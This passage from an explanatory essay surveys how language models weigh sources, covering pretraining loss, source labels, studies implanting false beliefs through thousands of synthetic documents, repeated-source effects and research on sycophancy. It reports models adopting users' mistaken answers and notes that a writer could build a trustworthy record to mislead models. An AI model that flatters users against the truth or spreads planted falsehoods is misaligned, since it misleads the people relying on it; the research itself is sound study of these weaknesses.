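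### Predicting the next word

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, developers run it over a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. At each point the model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training program then looks at the token that does come next and calculates a loss:

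loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

If the model gave that token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39, and if it gave 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and moves on. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 160 billion tokens. Someone reading eight hours a day would need about 2,700 years to read that much.

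Ngo's comparison fits pretraining well in one respect. Everything the model learns at this stage comes from what others wrote, so it depends on other people more completely than any person does. The students in Lille could at least roll their own wheels down the slope. The model gets plenty of practice, making predictions and receiving corrections billions of times, rather like Thomas Kuhn's physics students with their worked problems. But it practises writing about pendulums without ever seeing one swing, and if the text is wrong, the correction pushes the model towards the mistake.

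Suppose the collection includes reports on damp houses by a surveyor, who correctly calls nine in ten of them damp, and by an estate agent, who calls nine in ten of them dry. A model that gives "damp" a probability of 0.9 and "dry" 0.1 in the surveyor's reports has an average loss of 0.33 on that word. It gets the same loss on the agent's reports if it reverses those probabilities, but a loss of 2.08 if it keeps them. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for reproducing the agent's falsehoods as much as the surveyor's truths. If a page doesn't show who wrote it, and the two wrote equally many reports, the best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for each word.

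### Who chooses the texts

People use social learning strategies to decide whom to learn from, as when a newcomer to a harbour chooses which boat to follow. In pretraining, developers make many of these choices for the model by selecting what it reads. For example, one of the text collections Gao and colleagues used contains only the part of a larger collection that a filtering program had rated as high quality.

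Once the training text is chosen, the model usually gets no further help in weighing its sources. Gao and colleagues observe that people interpret a document in light of its source, while language models process all documents as equivalent samples. Their example is Tim Cook, the head of Apple, who appears online both in biographies and in jokes such as "Tim doesn't cook anymore". To indicate the source, they put each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of training. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

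The labelled model averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for an unlabelled model trained on the same 160 billion tokens. An unlabelled model needed 240 billion tokens to match the labelled one. The labelled model scored higher on seven of the tests and lower on the other three, and the researchers ran each version only once. They report similar gains with models of other sizes and other collections of text, which makes it less likely that the result was due to chance.

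The labels also let people steer the trained model. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% when the question followed the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it followed the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also helped on tests of general knowledge. The model had therefore learned something about how writing differs between sites that it could apply even to a site that doesn't exist.

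It is less clear whether the labels taught the model which sites to believe. After experiments with scrambled addresses, Gao and colleagues concluded that labels mainly group documents from the same source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that web addresses sped up learning, while quality scores and labels for topic and format made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that labels helped only if they were fine-grained. Labels that only sort writing into good and bad seem to be of little use to a model, perhaps because each one covers so many different writers.

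### Practice and feedback after pretraining

After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it is given. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, largely by letting it try them and strengthening whatever led to good results. Their feedback comes from two main sources.

Developers train language models partly on human opinion. People compare answers, and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) cites research showing that raters give higher marks to answers that agree with the user, so this training can reward agreement even when the user is wrong. Developers also use checks that a program can carry out, such as whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct.

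Trial and error adds the individual learning that pretraining lacks. The sequence resembles critical social learning, in which learners copy first and try for themselves when the copied behaviour fails. The resemblance is closest when a program can check the result, because a passed test is evidence that a method works, as a full net is for someone fishing. Approval from raters is more like neighbours' acceptance of somebody whose political views they like. As with people, this feedback can spread opinions that please, whether or not they are accurate.

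### Whether models only pass on what people know

In an influential 2025 article in the journal *Science*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and the political scientist Henry Farrell, with Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, argued that large models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that people should stop thinking of them mainly as intelligent agents. In their view, these technologies help people use information that others have accumulated, much as a library passes on knowledge without discovering it.

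Gopnik had earlier contrasted passing on knowledge with discovery, in a 2023 paper with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy. In one of their tasks, someone wants to draw a circle without a compass and can use a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is most closely associated with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children usually chose the teapot, and the language models of the time did worse. Gopnik and her colleagues suggested that imitating how people write about tools cannot replace exploring what tools can do.

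Two mathematical results from 2026 are hard to fit into the strict form of this view. In May, according to The Decoder, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Neither result was known before, so models do more than transmit existing knowledge.

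Both results rest on mathematics that people built up over centuries, and Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end. A defender of the view could cite this, but human mathematicians also start from what others gave them. The description of models as cultural technology still fits pretraining, but it doesn't fit models that have also had long practice on problems with checkable answers.

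Mathematics is also the easiest subject to check. Lean rejects a wrong step in a proof immediately, but there may never be a clear test of an outlook on regulation. These proofs show that a model trained on other people's writing can go beyond it where it gets reliable feedback. They provide little evidence about whether the same model judges well without that feedback, when it has to rely on its sources, as people do.

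### Learning which sources to rely on

A person who has often caught an estate agent saying false things trusts him less. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) was the first paper to show clearly that ordinary training can make a language model do something similar.

The researchers took a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters and trained it further on facts about 4,000 famous people, most of whose names they had replaced with meaningless strings. Some of the training text defined these strings, for example by stating that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. The rest was questions and answers about the people, for example that xyz was a queen. Every definition began with one of two meaningless six-character tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, while those with the second never did, so a string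 defined as Socrates might belong to somebody who lived in Britain.

In the second stage, the model read new definitions behind both tags, without any questions and answers. Nothing in this stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently. When the researchers then asked about the new people, the model answered more accurately about those whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. They repeated the procedure 20 times with new strings. Because the tags were random, any difference between them must have come from the first stage.

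The model had predicted both kinds of definition about equally well. So although training a model to predict the next word rewards it for imitating both the surveyor and the agent, it can still come to use one writer's statements more than the other's when it answers questions.

A model can also rely on the tag so much that it outweighs direct evidence. When the researchers made the tags informative only half the time, the model did not use them. But when the tags correctly predicted whether a definition was true 95% of the time, a false definition with the tag that usually marked true ones influenced the model's answers more than a true definition with the tag that usually marked false ones. This happened even though the training text contained answers that contradicted the false definition.

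The result calls for caution because the researchers describe the differences as small but significant, and they used artificial data. The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size. It largely depended on the person's name coming last in the definition. When the researchers asked directly whom a string stood for, the model did better on definitions marked with a third tag, which it had never seen, than on those marked with the reliable tag. If it had only learned to discount the unreliable tag, it should have treated the new tag and the reliable one about alike. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, although the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages into one.

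They also don't know for certain how the model learns to treat the tags differently. Training on a reliable definition may come to change the weights in a similar direction to training on a matching answer, so that learning the definition also improves the answer. They measured these directions and found that the directions agreed more for the reliable tag, even before the model had read the new definitions. Alternatively, the model may store the two kinds of definition differently and learn to retrieve only the useful kind. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the process more abstractly, as the model inferring how reliable a source is because that hypothesis explains the training data. This resembles how an ideal reasoner updates trust in a speaker, but a simpler process could produce the same behaviour.

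In a larger study, *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that citing credible names made hardly any difference to whether a model adopted false beliefs. They tried to implant 24 false claims in a model with 70 billion parameters, one claim at a time. For one, they generated 40,000 documents, including articles and textbooks, that described baking cakes at 450°F, 100 degrees hotter than usual. When they rewrote such documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, the model took up the false claims equally well in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday words lowered belief somewhat on some tests, but this also made the documents more generic.

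The two studies are compatible because the tags had a record of being right or wrong in the training text, while the names that Slocum and colleagues swapped in and out had none. The documents in the Slocum study also all agreed, so the model never had to choose between a good source and a bad one. Whether the documents were consistent and stated the claim directly mattered more than the names. Claims that already seemed plausible to the model were also easier to implant, much as people accept likely claims more readily than unlikely ones.

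One of their results is relevant to frames. A model trained only on paraphrases of a single description of the false claim answered direct questions about it as well as a model trained on many kinds of document. But it was much worse at using the claim in related problems, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Similarly, students can read a chapter and still be unable to do the exercises. Seeing varied cases seems to help both models and students apply what they read.

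Even then, a model could keep the old belief alongside the new one. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Physicists also seem to keep two accounts, since they answer more slowly when intuition and science disagree. The comparison is loose, because physicists know which account is correct, whereas the model's answer depended on the question.

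### Two sources that disagree

Sources also appear in the prompt, the text that a user or a search tool gives the model. Reading a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model must have learned earlier how to handle the sources in it.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 models whose weights anyone can download, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. They wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings, events and other things. The tables in each pair disagreed about one detail, such as someone's nationality. The models chose between the two answers, first without any sources and then with each table attributed to a source. The researchers measured how far the attribution shifted the probability of each answer. They presented every pair in both orders because models tend to favour an answer based on its position.

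All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. When both had sources, the models overall ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, cues that resemble prestige. Academic titles had only a weak influence.

Repetition could reverse the order. In one test, a government agency contradicted social media users. The table shows how far the models' preference changed when the claim from social media gained extra support:

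| Support for the claim from social media | Average change, in points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |

A second user should make a table more credible, but a second copy from the same user should not. The models did almost the opposite, responding to a repeated table nearly as strongly when both copies came from one user as when they came from two, and hardly responding to a second user when there was no second copy.

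Adults made a milder version of this mistake with the articles about Japan's economy, but not with the story about the bear at a school. Schuster and colleagues did not test whether models also notice dependence in a case as obvious as the bear story.

Telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the mistake but usually didn't restore the original order. The researchers then trained one small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. This training, combined with a similar instruction, cut the influence of repetition by 79% in one comparison and kept 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

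All these tests asked for an immediate choice between two answers, and many people would also pick one if they had to. The models could usually name the better source, which makes their behaviour more surprising. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), a set of media literacy tasks, gave models invented documents in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, forums and fan fiction, each with a web address. In the simplest task, only an untrustworthy document answered the question, and the instructions told the model to say that it didn't know unless it had a reliable source. Every model repeated the untrustworthy information more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always. The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one.

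All of these models could identify the better sources when asked. Some adults in Yousif and colleagues' study showed a similar gap between their opinion of the sources and their ratings. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better, apparently because writing down a judgment of each source made it easier to use that judgment.

Some models also give a claim less weight when the wording hints that it is hearsay. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, introduced the same sentence either as something the model had learned or with the words "Someone said that", and measured how far it changed the probability of a related claim. In 13 of 15 set-ups, the hearsay version moved the probability 2 to 9 points less. Models are right to discount hearsay, but the experiment can't show whether they discounted it by the right amount. Jhang also cites a large test by Ashkinaze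 and colleagues in which models relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. People in the experiment with blue and yellow dots did something similar when they had little evidence of anyone's accuracy.

Popularity and reliability often go together, and models seem to have learned a good deal about the reputations of real sources. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed models screenshots of the same news articles under the names of eight outlets. The model they studied most closely ranked the outlets much as a media-rating organisation does (a rank correlation of 0.88, though with only eight outlets it could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.26 and 1). It rated the *Daily Mail* too highly by that standard. A respected name also outweighed warning signs in the article itself. Following the name was partly correct, because the question was whether the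 page was a credible news source. It would be a clearer failure if the model had also believed particular claims that the article gave it reason to doubt.

### The user as a source

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to go along with a user's mistaken opinions. Researchers usually attribute it to training on human approval. Shapira and colleagues argue that it is better to think of the user as one source among several, whose word the model gives too much weight.

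Researchers gave four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They then added a claim that a wrong answer was right, using the wrong answer that another model rated most plausible. They attributed the claim to the user, a neutral third party or a more credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. Models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from a credible source than when it came from the user. The user had slightly more influence than a neutral third party making an equally unsupported claim. When the researchers stated how often a source had been right in the past, sources with better records had more influence. If the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually followed the credible source.

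A further test examined whether the user's mistaken opinion persuaded the model or the model was only being polite. In some conditions the model was told that the user would see its answer, and in others that only an independent grader would. The opinion had about the same effect in both. By contrast, students in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments conformed less when they could write their answers privately.

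A model that ignores a mistaken user may also ignore good advice. The researchers added questions that the models had first got wrong, and had the user or a credible source suggest the right answer. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's suggestions and 98% of a credible source's, while Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21% and 27%. Opus 5 was mostly harder to persuade in general, which made it seem much less sycophantic when only the user's suggestions were counted. Instructions designed to reduce sycophancy also made models less responsive to credible sources.

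To find out why the two go together, Shapira and colleagues searched two smaller models for the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to deference to users, and set them to zero. The models deferred less and kept nearly all their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from outside sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same. Two searches for deference to users share 70% to 85% of their weights, so the overlap is only partial.

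By contrast, adults in experiments usually move too little towards advice. The percentages for models and people are not directly comparable, because the model figures count changed answers and the human figures measure how far an estimate moves. Still, adults treat strangers' advice with fairly steady caution, while two models from the same company differed by more than 50 percentage points. How far a model defers seems to depend at least as much on its later training as on the human writing it first learned from.

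### Advisers who stand to gain

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave language models the stories about paid advisers that Oktar and colleagues had used with people. Each language model rated the recommendations, the advisers' goodwill and the appeal of the payments. The researchers then compared its ratings of the recommendations with people's ratings and with what the rational model predicts from the language model's other two sets of ratings.

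| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| o1 (a reasoning model) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (a small model) | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3-4B (a small model) | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The large models without separate reasoning were very close to people. Reasoning models did worse, the opposite of what Ahdritz and Kleiman found. The tasks differ, since one requires a careful refusal and the other requires graded ratings. Wu and colleagues also ran the reasoning models only 10 times per condition, against 40 for most others, and averaging fewer answers gives noisier results, which lowers correlations. DeepSeek-R1 did reasonably well when deciding for itself (0.79) but showed no sensible pattern when advising a user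 (−0.14).

The researchers also adapted Watson and Morgan's game, in which a player either receives another player's advice or spies on the answer that player gave. Like the people in that study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards a spied answer than towards advice, and further when the players were cooperating than when they were competing. People moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards a spied answer. When the models reasoned step by step, they moved more than 60% of the way in three of four cases. The researchers treat this as a sign of too much trust, but the other player had seen easier pictures, so a large move might have been reasonable.

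The language models' ratings fit the rational model much less well for real advertising. The researchers took 300 sponsored passages from YouTube videos, removed the product names, and asked three language models to rate the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the deal benefited the channel. The correlations with the rational model, which had been about 0.9 in the stories, ranged from about zero to 0.19. Adding one sentence that asked the language models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to 0.31 at best. The fit was worse for longer passages.

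This may mean that language models fail to account for motives unless something points to them, as Timothy Levine's theory would suggest of people. In the stories, the payments were obvious. But no people rated the same advertisements, so the study can't show that language models are less vigilant than people when judging advertisements. The rational model also considers only motives, while a language model rating a real product may reasonably use what the speaker says about it. All the language models tested are now old, and newer ones might do better.

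### Scientists and spiritual leaders

People often extend their respect for an expert to subjects outside that person's expertise. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) compares this tendency in people and six language models, using claims that are hard to check.

In the first study, the same vague New-Age statement was attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. Guan took the human data from an earlier study in 24 countries and gave the models the same trials as 301 of its participants. On a scale from 1 to 7, these participants rated statements from the scientist at 4.34 and statements from the spiritual leader at 3.69. Each model answered both as itself and in the role of the actual participants. The spiritual leader was more credible in ten of the 12 resulting combinations, and neither source was more credible in the other two.

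Guan then replaced the New-Age words with terms from physics such as "entropy", leaving the statements just as meaningless. The scientist was now rated higher in 10 of the 12 combinations, mainly because the spiritual leader's ratings fell. The models seem to rate how well the speaker suits the words. Training that rewards predicting which kinds of writer produce which kinds of sentence might explain this, although the study doesn't test that explanation. The study also used only two statements of each kind, so it is unclear how general the reversal is.

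The second study examined how confidence in a belief changes when experts admit that they don't know how something works. People who heard a trusted expert call the mechanism "a mystery" lost 1.13 points of confidence in a scientific belief and 0.61 in a religious one. When models answered in the participants' roles, confidence fell by between 1.01 and 1.58 points for scientific beliefs but hardly changed for religious ones. The models' answers exaggerated the human tendency to tolerate mystery more in religion than in science.

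The third study gave each speaker a track record. Two people in an invented village forecast the level of a river each week. One was right 18 times out of 20 and the other 10 times. All six models relied on the better forecaster for new forecasts. Both villagers then explained local events, such as a summer fever that might come from goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. Five of the six models gave the better forecaster's explanations extra weight for natural causes and almost none for spiritual ones. If he credited a river spirit with his success, the models also gave his explanations less weight for natural causes.

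Alvin Goldman would probably approve of some of this caution, since skill at predicting a river is weak evidence of knowledge about fevers and even weaker evidence of knowledge about ghosts. Low starting probabilities could also explain part of it, because even a reliable witness makes a near-impossible claim only slightly more likely. To account for this, Guan asked the models to answer as villagers in a place where spirits exist. The spiritual claims became more credible, but the gap remained in four of the five models. The models draw the boundary sharply, but there are no human answers to compare, so we don't know whether people would draw it less sharply.

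### Choosing and labelling training text

These experiments suggest that labelling text by its source is worthwhile, and that the label should identify the source fairly precisely. A model can learn what a tag implies about a text from the tag's track record, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed on a small scale. It has less to learn from if a million writers share the label "low quality" or go unnamed. Adding a famous name to a claim is a poor substitute, because the model may not weigh the claim accordingly.

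Labels also carry risks. A model may too easily accept the five mistakes of a source that is right 95 times in 100, and a writer who wants to mislead models could build up a good record first. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also warn that widely repeated conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings might look reliable to a model because so much other text agrees with them. The model would then resemble a person in an echo chamber, except that developers would have chosen the text it learns from.

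The tests with repeated tables concern prompts, so they don't prove that repetition has the same effect in training, but Slocum and colleagues did find that larger numbers of documents implanted false claims more firmly. Developers can keep one article from counting a thousand times by removing exact copies. They should be more careful about removing documents that merely agree, because a thousand writers who each looked at the evidence should count for more than one. Schuster and colleagues similarly think it would be inappropriate to delete repeated information from search results without regard to its source.

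Filtering training data improves models, but a model trained without any unreliable writers may be easily misled, just as someone who has never read an estate agent's description may be taken in by the first one. A model whose prompts will include advertising, rumours and fan fiction probably needs labelled examples of them in its training data.

Later training could then teach the model to use what it knows about sources. Examples in which the user is always wrong would teach stubbornness, so the examples should include users who are right, experts who are wrong, and claims that several people repeat from one witness. Developers would have to decide how much weight each source deserved. That is easy for a claim about a nationality in an invented table, but for a claim about what a city should do with its coast, they would be passing on their own frame.
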